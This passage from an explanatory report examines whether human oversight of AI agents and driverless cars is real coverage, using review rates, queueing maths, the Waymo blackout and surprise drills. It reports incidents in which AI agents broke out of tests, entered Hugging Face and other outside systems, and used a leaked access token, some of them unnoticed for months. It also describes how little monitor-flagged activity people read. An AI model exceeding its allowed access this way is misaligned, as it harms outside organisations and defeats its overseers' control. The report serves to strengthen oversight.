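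### How much of the agents' work do people read?

Most of what AI monitors flag never reaches a person. Pistillo and colleagues collected figures from Anthropic, including some from its August 2026 risk report. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts (records of agents' sessions) a week. Software filters and summarises the flagged transcripts, and people read about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. Anthropic has also reported that the monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million a week. People read about one in every one to two million of these.

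OpenAI's March 2026 figures imply that it sent between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 of its internal coding agents' sessions to people for review. This is at least ten times Anthropic's rate. The comparison is rough because Anthropic's figures cover only its most-used internal platform and the two companies may divide their agents' work into records of different lengths.

A low rate would carry little risk if the filter always picked out the 50 worst transcripts. If it picked flags at random, people would miss nearly everything, and an incident that produced 20 flags would have a 1% chance of a person seeing any of them. The chance would be 30% for an attack by 700 agents, the number that METR and Redwood Research counted in the Hugging Face break-in, if each agent set off one flag.

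The filter surely does much better than chance, but nobody outside Anthropic can say how much better. Anthropic has acknowledged that it did not test the summaries and human reviews extensively. Planting errors on purpose, as a later section describes, would be one way to measure how well the filter works.

Anthropic's reviews almost always happen within a week of the session, or within a few days for a new model. That is fast enough to discover that a model misbehaves repeatedly, but far too slow to stop an attack. Agents entered Hugging Face on 11 July and had finished by 13 July. These reviewers are closer to auditors than to on-call approvers, so a company shouldn't count their hours as part of a staffed window.

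Pistillo and colleagues worry that a sudden incident could overwhelm reviewers, but their example probably exaggerates the danger. In it, an incident produces 5,000 flags and people can read only 50 a week, so clearing the backlog takes 100 weeks. This compares raw flags with the number that people read after filtering. An extra 5,000 flags would add only 5% to Anthropic's usual week, and if the filter passed on the usual one in 2,000, people would have two or three more transcripts to read.

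If all 5,000 flags came from the same attack, reading a handful might also be enough to justify stopping everything. The paper acknowledges that reviewers could work faster in an emergency. A more realistic danger is that the flags come from several unrelated problems, so stopping the first doesn't stop the others, or that a flood of minor flags hides a serious one.

### Incidents that nobody was called about

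On-call staff can respond only if something alerts them. After OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts from its own tests and announced on 30 July that its models had also broken into other organisations' systems, in three incidents. The scan missed some transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth incident, which dated from January.

A letter from US Rep. Casar's office points out that one of the incidents took place in April and went unnoticed for about three months. It adds that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggests the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. This is a critic's reading, but Anthropic itself says that OpenAI's disclosure prompted the investigation.

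The table compares the delays in these cases.

| Incident | Detection delay | Review and mitigation delays |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, July | About 8 days | 5 hours 34 minutes until staff began to stop the runs |
| OpenAI's agent on the internet, September | Up to 15 minutes | 2 hours 33 minutes |
| Anthropic's incident of April | About 3 months | The test had long finished |
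| Anthropic's incident of January | About 7 months | The test had long finished |

The first row covers the time from 04:38 UTC on 11 July, when the agents first obtained secrets from Hugging Face's systems, to the alert on 19 July. That alert concerned OpenAI's own systems, so it was partly luck that detection took only eight days. The delay after the alert made up less than 3% of the total. For that break-in and both of Anthropic's incidents, more people on the rota would have helped very little without better monitoring.

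Anthropic has since built a classifier, a program that recognises attempts to escape from a test. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and then alerts a person. Because the task has already ended, waiting until Monday morning to answer the alert delays some research but doesn't leave an agent running unchecked all weekend. The company still needs someone on call to decide whether to restart the test, but that decision can usually wait. An escape that the classifier doesn't recognise still alerts nobody.

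Monitoring can also be off without anyone noticing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that some of Anthropic's safety filters did not run on traffic from outside contractors between May 2025 and April 2026. The setting that stopped the filters from blocking dangerous requests also stopped them from recording any. On-call staff would have been unable to tell whether the lack of alerts meant that there were no problems or that the filters were off. Regular test alerts would have exposed the fault if they had gone through the contractors' connection.

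Frenkel and colleagues report that advanced AI systems at Google, Meta and Anthropic escaped from tests and attacked outside computers without the companies' knowledge. If the companies didn't know, their on-call arrangements weren't used, so the incidents can't show whether those arrangements work.

In August, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol, had gone beyond the boundaries of a simulated network during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. The model registered accounts with outside internet services and used an access token that another company's agent had left in public. The agents had access to the open internet but no explicit instructions on how they could and could not use it, which AISI considers a possible contributing cause.

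Unclear instructions cause problems for on-call staff as well as agents. A person alerted that the model was registering an account would first have had to check whether the test allowed it. At 03:00, with the test's designer asleep, that could easily have taken longer than the 30 minutes OpenAI now gives its teams. A rule to pause the model whenever the answer is uncertain would at least have kept it from opening more accounts during the check.

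## How many people does a staffed window need?

OpenAI's 30-minute rule relies on somebody being free to look at the alert. Whether anyone is free depends on how many people a company has on duty and how much work reaches them.

### Filling one post all week

A week has 168 hours, so keeping one approver at a desk at all times takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each. In a letter to US Senator Edward Markey, the self-driving truck company Aurora (2026) describes remote staff who work 12-hour shifts, four days one week and three the next. They average 42 hours a week, so four people cover all 168 hours.

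This arithmetic doesn't account for holidays or sick days. Suppose each employee has 25 days of leave, 10 public holidays and 5 sick days a year. That leaves 220 of 260 weekdays, or 1,760 hours. One post needs 8,760 hours a year, which takes 4.98 people. A team of five therefore has only 40 hours a year to spare. If one of them resigns and the company needs three months to hire a replacement, the team is about 400 hours short. A 15-minute handover at each of three daily shift changes raises the requirement to 5.1 people, and working-time law can raise it further.

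### Google's minimum team sizes

An on-call engineer who can sleep or do other work between calls costs much less than someone at a desk. Google wants its reliability engineers to spend at least half their time on engineering projects and no more than a quarter on call. It also assumes that two people are always on call, a primary and a secondary. If *N* engineers share these two posts equally, each is on call for 2/*N* of the time, so a team needs at least eight engineers to stay within the limit. In a team of eight with week-long shifts, each engineer is on call one week in four.

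Google's minimum for a team split between two sites is six engineers at each. If each site covers half the day, four at each would be enough to keep everyone's on-call hours to a quarter of the week, but Google asks for six partly so that each site has a critical mass of engineers. The split team has four more people than the minimum for a single site, but each is on call for an average of 28 hours a week instead of 42, and nobody has to work at night.

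Eight engineers is the minimum. If one leaves, the other seven are each on call 29% of the time, so a team needs nine to keep to the rule after a resignation.

These numbers work only if calls are rare. Google found that an incident takes six hours on average, including the follow-up work, and so allows at most two per 12-hour shift. Approval requests take less time but can arrive much more often. Six requests an hour at 15 minutes each add up to 90 minutes of work every hour, more than one person can do.

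### How long a request waits

Two approvers can do 120 minutes of work an hour, but queues still form when requests need only 90, because requests sometimes arrive close together and some take much longer than others. Two approvers would be enough if a request arrived every ten minutes and always took 15 minutes to decide.

The *Erlang C formula*, named after a Danish mathematician who studied telephone exchanges, estimates the chance of having to queue. Besanson applies it to requests from AI agents, using these symbols:

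- λ is the average number of requests that arrive per hour.
- μ is the average number that one approver can decide per hour.
- *c* is the number of approvers on duty.
- ρ = λ / (*c*μ) is the share of the time that each approver is busy.
- *P* is the probability that a new request has to wait because every approver is busy.
- *W* is the mean wait before an approver starts on a request, counting those that don't wait as zero.

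The mean wait is

*W* = *P* / (*c*μ − λ)

To find *P*, let *a* = λ/μ and *T* = *a*ᶜ / (*c*! × (1 − ρ)). Then

*P* = *T* / (1 + *a* + *a*²/2! + … + *a*ᶜ⁻¹/(*c* − 1)! + *T*)

In the example, λ is 6 and μ is 4, so *a* is 1.5. With three approvers, ρ is 0.5 and *T* is 1.125. The terms before *T* in the denominator add up to 3.625, so *P* is 1.125 / 4.75 = 0.237, or 24%. The mean wait is 0.237 / (12 − 6) hours, or 2.4 minutes. The probability of waiting longer than *t* hours is *P* × e^(−(*c*μ − λ)*t*), which is 5% for 15 minutes.

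| Approvers on duty | Share of time each is busy | Mean wait | Wait over 15 minutes | Decided within 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 38% | 27 seconds | 0.6% | 86% |
| 3 | 50% | 2.4 minutes | 5% | 82% |
| 2 | 75% | 19 minutes | 39% | 57% |
| 1 | 100% | Grows without limit | Nearly all, in time | Falls towards zero |

The last column includes the time spent on the decision itself, so it corresponds to real coverage with a 30-minute response deadline if the decisions are competent. It cannot rise much above 86% however many approvers the company hires, because the formula assumes that decision times vary widely, with about 14% of decisions taking more than half an hour even when an approver starts immediately. To do better, the company would have to make requests easier to judge.

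Six requests arrive each hour, and one approver can handle only four. After an eight-hour shift, about 16 requests are waiting, and the next to arrive will wait four hours.

### From three approvers to two

Cutting from three approvers to two over a holiday makes the mean wait eight times as long. This is an ordinary cut, smaller than the cut of half or more that most security teams in Semperis's 2025 survey made. A manager may not expect the longer wait, because each of the two remaining approvers is still idle a quarter of the time. Keeping a third approver on duty at all hours would mean employing about five more people.

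The two who remain can shorten the queue by reading less of each request. If they spent 9 minutes on each one instead of 15, the mean wait would fall back to about 2.4 minutes, and a manager who tracked only waiting times would think the staff cut had done no harm.

Splitting requests into separate queues also lengthens the wait. If each of the two approvers had a separate queue with three requests an hour, the mean wait would be 45 minutes instead of 19, because one approver could sit idle while the other had a backlog. Companies create separate queues when only certain people may approve certain actions. That restriction may still be worth the delay if it prevents bad approvals.

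Besanson argues that a company can't decide which actions need approval without also deciding how many approvers to employ. He says human oversight fails if the mean wait is longer than the action stays reversible. This test is useful but too lenient. If an action stays reversible for 20 minutes, two approvers with a mean wait of 19 minutes pass the test, even though a third of requests wait longer than 20 minutes. A company should instead set a limit on the share of requests that miss the deadline, counting both the wait and the time needed to decide.

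When waits are too long, Besanson recommends adding staff, blocking the action outright or refusing it if nobody can answer in time. He also suggests tightening the rule that sends actions to a person, but he says this produces more requests. Asking earlier may leave more time for each decision, but it won't shorten the queue.

### Waymo in the San Francisco blackout

The formula assumes that requests arrive independently, but one fault can trigger requests from many machines at once. Suppose 30 requests arrive together on top of the usual six an hour. Three approvers clear 12 an hour, so the queue shrinks by six an hour and takes about four and a half hours to disappear. Two approvers need about 14 hours.

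Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had a surge of this kind on Saturday 20 December 2025, when a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes send a request for a remote employee to confirm that they may go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog.

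Waymo (2026) gave California's transport regulator a fuller account. Some lights were out by noon, but the cars had few problems for the first five hours. At about 17:00, requests rose well above normal and answers slowed. Some cars stood at dark intersections until someone replied. Waymo suspended its taxi service at about 17:55.

Between noon and 23:00, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which, by the regulator's definition, the car could not proceed without outside help. Waymo points out that not all of these were at dark signals and some were due to traffic or other drivers. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority says workers had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times and one ambulance was delayed for 40 minutes.

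City officials had to wait too. The Voice of San Francisco reported from a public hearing in March that they called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and that one employee was on hold for 53 minutes. The mayor reached an executive almost immediately. Waymo told the hearing that it had since introduced a form of triage for urgent problems. This should help, because a call about a car blocking a fire engine shouldn't wait behind a call about one blocking an empty street.

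Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Part of the problem was that the cars stayed put when nobody answered. This is usually safe for one car but dangerous when many do it at once, as is switching off a trading program. Aurora says its trucks carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway, if nobody answers. Waymo's cars can also look for a place to park if they lose their connection to remote staff, but in the blackout they were still connected and waiting for an answer.

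Delays can also cause further requests. Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford Law School, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have needed to free them in a particular order. That is difficult if remote staff handle each car separately. A car that waits too long for an answer adds to the traffic, which can create situations that other cars also need help with. Erlang C doesn't account for these extra requests, so it underestimates how quickly a queue can grow.

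AI agents could produce similar surges. If a login service fails, 200 agents may reach the same obstacle within a minute and all request permission to work around it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), lists oversight that saturates faster than people can intervene as one of safety researchers' concerns.

### Waymo's remote staff

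Two months after the blackout, Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported that about 70 remote agents were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per agent. In a letter that Markey published, Waymo wrote that about half of the agents were in the United States, in Arizona and Michigan, and half in two cities in the Philippines. The 70 are only the agents on duty, not the whole team, as The Voice of San Francisco described them. At five employees per post, Waymo would need about 350 people.

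The average load during the blackout doesn't look overwhelming. If every one of 7,000 crossings between noon and 23:00 had produced one request, 70 agents would have received about nine each per hour. Waymo says most exchanges take seconds. Even at a minute each, the agents would have been busy about 15% of the time.

This estimate is rough, because the number on duty in December may have been different, the agents also served other cities, and a car could ask more than once. But it suggests the timing of requests mattered more than the daily total. Waymo also sends each request only to agents with the right certification, so fewer than 70 may have been able to answer it.

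Outsiders can't check whether self-driving companies have enough remote staff. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, found that all seven companies it questioned refused to disclose how often their cars ask for help. Waymo also declined to tell the San Francisco hearing its ratio of remote staff to cars. That ratio would be of little use without the frequency of requests, because one agent can easily cover 43 cars if each asks for help once a day, but not if each asks every minute.

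Markey's office objects to the staff in the Philippines partly because messages take longer to reach them, about 250 milliseconds one way compared with 150 for American sites. An extra tenth of a second hardly matters when a car is waiting minutes for somebody to become free. The office is also concerned that overseas agents don't need an American driving licence, which is more relevant to whether they give good advice.

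Waymo expects its cars to ask for help less often per mile as they improve, and plans to adjust staffing accordingly. This makes sense for ordinary days but could leave the company less prepared for a blackout. If normal requests fall by half and Waymo halves its staff, a surge of the same size will give each person twice as much work. Waymo also has a separate incident team on duty around the clock and more than 100 specialists it can call. How much they help in a surge depends on how many of them can answer cars' requests and how soon they can start.

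### When more review makes a system less safe

Erlang C also assumes that approvers never get tired. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated what happens if they do. The study used 125 actions that a coding agent might take, many of them chosen because they were hard to judge. Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block, and counted the last two groups as dangerous. A language model scored most of the actions for risk, and fixed rules scored the clear cases. Every action that scored above a chosen threshold went to a simulated reviewer, and the rest ran automatically.

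The reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a capacity *C*, measured in reviews. Each further review lowers the chance of catching one by two percentage points, until it reaches 20%:

reliability after ℓ reviews = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*))

When more actions go to the reviewer, fewer dangerous ones run automatically, but the reviewer tires sooner. The table compares sending every action with sending the share that gives the safest result.

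| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if all are sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At every capacity, reviewing everything was less safe than reviewing about two-thirds of the actions. Turan presents this as a consequence of the assumed fatigue curve, not as a finding about real people. No human reviewers took part, and nobody knows whether real reliability falls by two points per review or by a tenth of that. The simulated reviewer also starts with perfect reliability and never takes a break.

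The set of actions is also unusual, because two-thirds of them are dangerous, whereas a real agent's requests are mostly harmless. The labels are one person's judgement, and three simulated reviewers with different attitudes to risk agreed only moderately on which actions were risky. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to any real company. The general point is more convincing, because it depends only on people becoming less careful after many reviews, which fits the approval fatigue that Mitchell and colleagues describe.

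The simulation has only one reviewer, so it doesn't include the option of hiring more. Under its assumptions, five fresh reviewers, each with a capacity of 25, could split the 125 actions and catch every dangerous one. Sending fewer actions for review is best only if the company can't add reviewers or give them a rest.

With two approvers instead of three, requests wait longer for an answer, and the approvers also catch less because they are more tired. At six requests an hour, a 12-hour shift brings 72 requests. Three approvers handle 24 each, just within a capacity of 25. Two handle 36 each, and by the last request their reliability is 78% according to Turan's formula.

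Waymo's letter to Markey describes some precautions against fatigue. Agents can log out when they are tired, and the system gives their work to others. This is sensible, but in a surge every agent who takes a break lengthens the queue for the rest. Waymo also measures how quickly agents handle requests and whether they are correct, and measuring speed could encourage tired staff to hurry.

### Allowing less when fewer people are on duty

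A company that can't keep three approvers on duty over a holiday can reduce the number of requests instead. The table shows how many requests a team can handle while keeping the mean wait to about two and a half minutes or less, again assuming each decision takes 15 minutes. The right-hand column lists what a software company might allow its agents to do.

| Approvers on duty | Requests per hour | What agents may do |
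|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | Anything the gate permits with approval |
| 2 | 3 | Urgent changes and payments, while deletions wait |
| 1 | 1 every two hours | Routine work, with requests only for urgent repairs |
| 0 | None | Routine work that needs no approval and is easy to undo |

If a team of three approvers loses one, the number of requests it can handle falls by half, and if it loses two, the number falls by more than 90%. Small teams need more slack because a colleague is less likely to be free when one approver is busy.

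The gate should count only the approvers who have accepted duty, not everyone on the rota, so that the limit drops at once if someone falls ill on Christmas Eve. A company can also run fewer agents, which reduces requests without changing anyone's permissions. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, will make fewer cars available, bring in more staff or move work to another centre.

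Since the blackout, Waymo has mainly reduced requests by letting its cars decide more for themselves. A Waymo director told Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, that staff can now mark an area as having a power cut, and that cars there no longer need to ask about dark signals. Dropping this check is reasonable if remote staff almost always told the cars to go, and Waymo says it introduced the check out of caution in its early days. But the company has not published how often staff told a car to wait, so it is unclear whether the check was unnecessary or staff simply had no time to do it.

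A gate also needs a way to spot a surge early. At an average of six requests an hour, eight or more would arrive within the same 15 minutes by chance only about once every two months. Such a burst could be a sign of a shared fault, and the gate could respond by stopping agents from starting new work and calling in more staff. Waymo has added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. In December it suspended its service about 55 minutes after the surge began, and even then it let passengers finish their trips.

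Jobs that software agents have already started can also keep producing requests after the limit drops, so the gate should apply the lower limit early, as with the last safe start. If one of three approvers leaves at 17:00 on Christmas Eve and jobs typically last two hours, the limit for new jobs should drop at 15:00.

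## How can an organisation find out whether its coverage is real?

Lowering the limits on agents at Christmas works only if the approvers who accepted duty answer. A company can check this in three ways. It can look up how quickly people answered past requests at different hours of the week and on holidays. It can make unannounced *test calls*, sending a harmless request to whoever is on duty and timing the reply. It can also plant errors by sending an approver a request they should refuse and seeing whether they do.

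The table shows which of the eight links between a request and a decision each method tests.

| Method | What it tests | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Past response times | Whether an answer came by the deadline | Whether the approver understood the request, and any hour with few requests |
| Test call that needs only an acknowledgement | The rota, the sending and arrival of the message, and whether the approver wakes | Understanding, authority and access |
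| Test call that needs a login and a decision | The same, plus authority, access and the deadline | Understanding |
| Planted error during a normal working day | Understanding | Whether anyone answers at night |

A planted error sent without warning at 03:00 on a holiday would test the whole chain at once, but if nobody answered, the company would not learn whether the approver could have spotted the error. It makes sense to start with simpler methods, and to check the rota for gaps before calling anyone, since a test call is wasted if nobody is scheduled to answer it.

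### Response times by hour

For each request, the gate should record when it sent the message, when someone opened it, when they decided, and whether the decision later proved wrong. Hours should be in the approver's local time, and holidays those of the approver's site. A company with 2,000 requests a year averages only 12 for each of the week's 168 hours, so it is better to group the hours into larger blocks. The table gives an invented example with a 30-minute response deadline.

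| Block | Hours a year | Requests | Answered in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office hours, 09:00–17:00 | 2,008 | 1,800 | 98% |
| Weekday evenings, 17:00–23:00 | 1,506 | 120 | 85% |
| Weeknights, 23:00–09:00 | 2,510 | 50 | 60% |
| Weekends | 2,496 | 25 | 72% |
| Public holidays | 240 | 5 | 40% |

Real coverage is a share of time, so each block has to count in proportion to its hours. Approvers answered 96% of all requests in time, but weighting the blocks by hours puts coverage at 76% at most, and lower if some of the decisions were bad. The 96% is higher because most requests came from people who were at work when their colleagues were. An agent that sends requests evenly around the clock would get timely answers to only 76% of them.

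Averages can hide failures as well. If approvers answer nine requests in four minutes each and never answer the tenth, the average response time is still four minutes, because the tenth has no response time to include. The company should measure the share of requests that missed the deadline. Even this share can be misleadingly low if employees have learned that nobody answers at night and have stopped asking.

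Approvers missed the deadline for 20 of 50 weeknight requests, so this company already knows that its weeknight coverage is bad. It should fix that first, then use test calls to check the repair. The holiday figure is much less certain because it rests on two successes out of five. The true success rate could be between about 5% and 85%, and waiting for enough requests to narrow that range could take years.

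### A surprise drill at a nuclear plant

American nuclear plants call in extra staff during an emergency, and their emergency plans set deadlines for filling each post. On Friday 31 January 2003, the Beaver Valley plant in Pennsylvania held an unannounced drill. According to NRC (2003), a letter from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission to the plant, staff filled only one of 12 radiation protection posts within the required time, which was 30 minutes for some posts.

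The plant took 95 minutes to fill all 12 technician posts, according to a later NRC inspection. Its main remedy was to give the technicians pagers and mobile phones, so the problem was probably that the message did not reach them. NRC inspectors also found that the plant had never tested whether it could call in these technicians, although its plan had always listed the 12 posts.

The technicians all relied on the same way of being contacted, so the drill was closer to one test than to 12, and the result does not mean that each technician had an independent 11 in 12 chance of failing. The drill is also more than 20 years old and is weak evidence of how plants perform today. But it shows how much a single surprise test can reveal when nobody has tried one before.

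NRC's *Emergency Response Organization Staffing and Augmentation System* (2026), the procedure inspectors have followed since July, has a useful definition of response time. Unless a plant has an approved alternative, the clock starts when the plant declares an emergency of "alert" level or higher and stops when the person is ready to do the job. If someone answers the phone one minute after the declaration but needs another hour to reach the plant and prepare, the response time is 61 minutes, though many software companies would record it as one minute.

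Inspectors review the arrangements every two years. They look at a sample of rotas for nights, recent weekends and holidays, and check that call-in drills take account of travel time. The procedure mentions unannounced drills outside working hours as one form of evidence that staff can arrive in time, but it also accepts a check that enough of them live close to the plant. At Beaver Valley, that check could have found nothing wrong if the technicians lived nearby but had no pagers.

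The procedure is also lenient about backup systems. If nobody has tested the backup method of calling staff in, inspectors interview some staff about how to use it, but only if time permits. Staff at Rogers could probably have described their emergency plan in such an interview, but they couldn't carry it out without a working phone network.

### Testing contacts who should answer day and night

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs exercises called ConvEx to prepare countries for nuclear emergencies. The simplest, ConvEx-1, tests whether national contact points answer at any hour and how quickly. According to the IAEA, they must be reached within a set time, and the exercise also confirms their registered contact details. This is close to what a company needs because it tests both the contact list and the people on it.

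The results are less useful to outsiders. In its 2025 report to member states, the IAEA counts 13 ConvEx exercises across all levels and says it evaluates its regular tests of emergency communication channels and shares the analysis. The report's chapter on emergencies does not give the proportion of contact points that answered in time.

Tsunami-warning systems publish more. The *25th IOTWMS Communications Test Report* (2022), from the intergovernmental group responsible for warnings in the Indian Ocean (ICG/IOTWMS), describes a test on 7 December 2022. After an imaginary magnitude 9.0 earthquake, centres in Australia, India and Indonesia each sent four messages to national warning centres within 45 minutes. They used email, text message, fax and GTS, a network for exchanging weather data.

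Messages arrived 90% of the time by GTS, 82% by email, 58% by text message and 29% by fax. Most emails took no more than four minutes, but one fax took over five hours to reach Malaysia. These figures come from logs that the national centres filled in themselves.

At least one email reached 21 of the 22 participating centres, but only 10 said they had sent back the online status report that the test required. A company that measured only delivery would have recorded 95% success, compared with 45% for replies. Some of the centres that didn't reply may have had trouble with the website or the form, since the report recommends more training in how to use it, but that would still be a failure in an emergency. Three other countries did not take part, and counting them lowers the reply rate to 10 out of 25.

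The test also took place under favourable conditions. The organisers sent instructions 20 days ahead, and it began at 08:00 in South Africa and 14:00 in Singapore. All 25 tests since 2011 were on a Wednesday. The 2004 tsunami, which killed more than 200,000 people around the Indian Ocean, struck on Sunday 26 December. Even many more Wednesday tests would reveal very little about who would answer on the day after Christmas.

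A Caribbean exercise produced better results, but it was easier because the organisers had set the date and hour ten months earlier and national contact points only had to receive a test message to pass. *Exercise CARIBE WAVE 26* (Maisonet González and von Hillebrandt, 2026) reports that 94% of them received it on Thursday 19 March 2026. The target was 100%, and the figure had been 100% in both previous years.

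The fall from 100% to 94% amounts to about three contact points. It may not mean that any message was lost, because 45 of the region's 48 countries and territories took part, which is also 94%. The same exercise revealed a more serious weakness in the equipment, which staff can't make up for by answering calls quickly. If a real tsunami had occurred that day, data from only 86 of the region's 182 sea-level stations would have been available.

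| Test | Notice given | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver Valley, January 2003 | None | Post filled within the plan's deadline | 1 of 12 |
| Indian Ocean, December 2022 | At least 20 days | At least one email received | 21 of 22 |
| Indian Ocean, December 2022 | At least 20 days | Status report sent back | 10 of 22 |
| Caribbean, March 2026 | About 10 months | Test message received | 94% |

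These tests are too different to show how much advance notice improves results. The two Indian Ocean rows are the fairest comparison because they describe the same centres on the same day. They suggest that receiving a message is much easier than acting on it.

American tsunami tests do require an answer. The National Tsunami Warning Center's *Public Tsunami Message Number 1* (2026) asked state warning points on the east coast to respond, so that the centre could measure transmission times. It went out at 12:31 Eastern time on a Tuesday, when most offices are staffed. The US National Weather Service also announces the dates of its monthly tests. For example, Mullusky's *National Tsunami Warning Center Routine Communications Tests* (2026) gave the date of a June test. Advance notice probably helps to prevent public alarm, but a company testing its own approvers doesn't have that reason to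 warn them.

Missing results can also make coverage look better than it is. Only 11 countries submitted results from a communications test in the Pacific on 5 November 2024, according to UNESCO/IOC. Countries that did badly may be less likely to report, so an average of the 11 could be too favourable. A company should count a missing result from an approver as a failure, unless it can show that the test itself went wrong.

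### How many test calls are enough?

Suppose a company makes *n* test calls and every one succeeds. If the true failure rate is *p* and the calls are independent, the chance of this happening is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that the company can't rule out at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

| Calls, all successful | Failure rate could still be about |
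|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

Thirty successful calls rule out only failure rates above roughly 10%. If one of the 30 fails, the limit rises to 15%. Ruling out rates above 1% would take almost six years at one call a week, and by then most of the approvers and much of the software would have changed.

Test calls are much better at exposing a bad arrangement than at proving a good one. If 22% of requests fail, as in the invented eight-link chain, ten calls have a 92% chance of producing at least one failure, so a company that has never tested its rota can learn a lot from its first ten.

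The formula gives an overly optimistic result if the calls are not independent. Thirty successful calls to one approver are not evidence that a colleague who takes the other half of the nights can be reached. Three calls to the same person on the same holiday depend on the same phone and the same state of health, so they provide little more evidence than one call. To find shared causes of failure, the company could occasionally call both approvers at once, or switch off the main paging service and check whether the backup reaches them.

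### Aiming at the doubtful hours

If a company makes one test call on each of 52 random days a year, only about 1.4 of those calls will fall on its ten public holidays (52 × 10/365). It has a 24% chance of missing all ten holidays in a year. At that rate, it would need 21 years to make 30 holiday calls.

The table compares 52 calls at random times with 52 in the hours for which the invented company has the least evidence. Each limit is the highest failure rate that the company could not rule out if every call succeeded.

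| Block | Random calls | Limit | Aimed calls | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office hours | 12 | 22% | 0 | Use past records |
| Weekday evenings | 9 | 28% | 6 | 39% |
| Weeknights | 15 | 18% | 20 | 14% |
| Weekends | 15 | 18% | 16 | 17% |
| Public holidays | 1 | 95% | 10 | 26% |

The random plan makes 12 calls during office hours, for which the company already has records of 1,800 real requests. Moving most of those calls to holidays lowers the holiday limit from 95% to 26%. That is still high, but the only ways to lower it further are to combine several years or to assume that holidays resemble other days off. That assumption is risky because people travel more at Christmas than on an ordinary Sunday.

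A program should choose random times within each block and keep them from everyone on the rota. The test call should go through the normal gate to whoever is on duty and require a login and a decision, such as refusing to delete an empty test database. The clock should stop only when the gate records that decision. If a real incident is under way, the program can move the call to another time in the same block, and the company can use its response to the incident as evidence instead.

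The overall success rate has to give each block of hours its proper weight, as with past response times. Otherwise a company that concentrates its test calls in bad hours will make its coverage look worse than it is, and a manager may be tempted to go back to calling at easier times, such as Wednesdays.

### Planted errors

An approver who logs in and answers within two minutes may still approve the wrong thing. An organisation can test for this by planting errors. Pistillo and colleagues give two precedents from the United States. The Transportation Security Administration, which screens airline passengers, projects images of imaginary weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays and measures how often they notice. Clinical laboratories must process samples whose results only the tester knows, alongside patients' samples, or face sanctions.

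AI companies have begun to test their automated monitors in a similar way. Apollo Research planted failures of varying severity in records of real agents' work to see what monitoring tools from Anthropic and OpenAI would miss. But in November 2026, Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo reported that nobody had run, or at least publicly shared, a comparable test of the people who review what the monitors flag. OpenAI lists reliability standards for its human reviewers as future work.

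Apollo Research carries out this kind of test, so it could benefit if governments required more of them. But its argument is sound, because a good result for the monitor is weak evidence that the whole process works. Suppose a monitor flags 90% of planted errors, a filter passes half of those flags to a person, and the person recognises 80% of the errors they see. The company then catches only 36% of the errors (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8), although a test of the monitor alone would show 90%.

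Pistillo and colleagues propose planting flaws throughout the agents' work and measuring the share that gets past both monitors and people. For major decisions that a company reserves for people, such as whether to release a model, they would measure how often people reject an agent's flawed proposal.

If a company plants flaws throughout the agents' work, few will reach a person, so it also needs to put some directly into the reviewers' queue. Adding one transcript with a planted error to the roughly 50 that Anthropic's staff read each week would increase their reading by 2% and produce about 50 results a year. If they caught 40 out of 50, the true detection rate would probably be between 66% and 90%.

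For an approver, the planted error could be a request to delete a customer's database, with a line in the message showing that the customer logged in on Tuesday. The approver must be able to see this evidence, or catching the error will be a matter of luck. The gate must also block the deletion even if the approver says yes, and the safest way to do this is to point the request at a copy. Afterwards, the company should tell the approver what they missed.

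The company also needs to count how often approvers refuse harmless requests. Someone who refuses everything would catch every planted error, but the agents would get no work done.

### When people expect a test

Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that planted errors probably make detection look better than it is, because reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test. An approver who has just heard about the programme may read every request twice for a month, so the measured detection rate is best treated as an upper limit.

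An organisation can check whether approvers recognise its test calls by comparing response times for tests and real requests from the same hours. If approvers answer test calls in 5 minutes and real requests in 20, they have probably learned to recognise the tests. The wording may reveal which calls are tests, or someone may be warning colleagues after the first call of the evening.

Some change in behaviour is welcome. An approver who sees a bad request every week is likely to read more carefully than one who sees one a year. But this benefit may disappear when the tests stop, so a company can't run them for three months and then rely on the results for three years.

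Tests can also give people a reason to ignore real alarms. Like the Optus engineers who blamed an upgrade, an approver might assume that a strange request at 03:00 is only a test. Approvers should treat every request as real until the gate confirms otherwise. If tests and real requests call for the same response, an approver gains nothing by guessing which it is.

### The cost in sleep and goodwill

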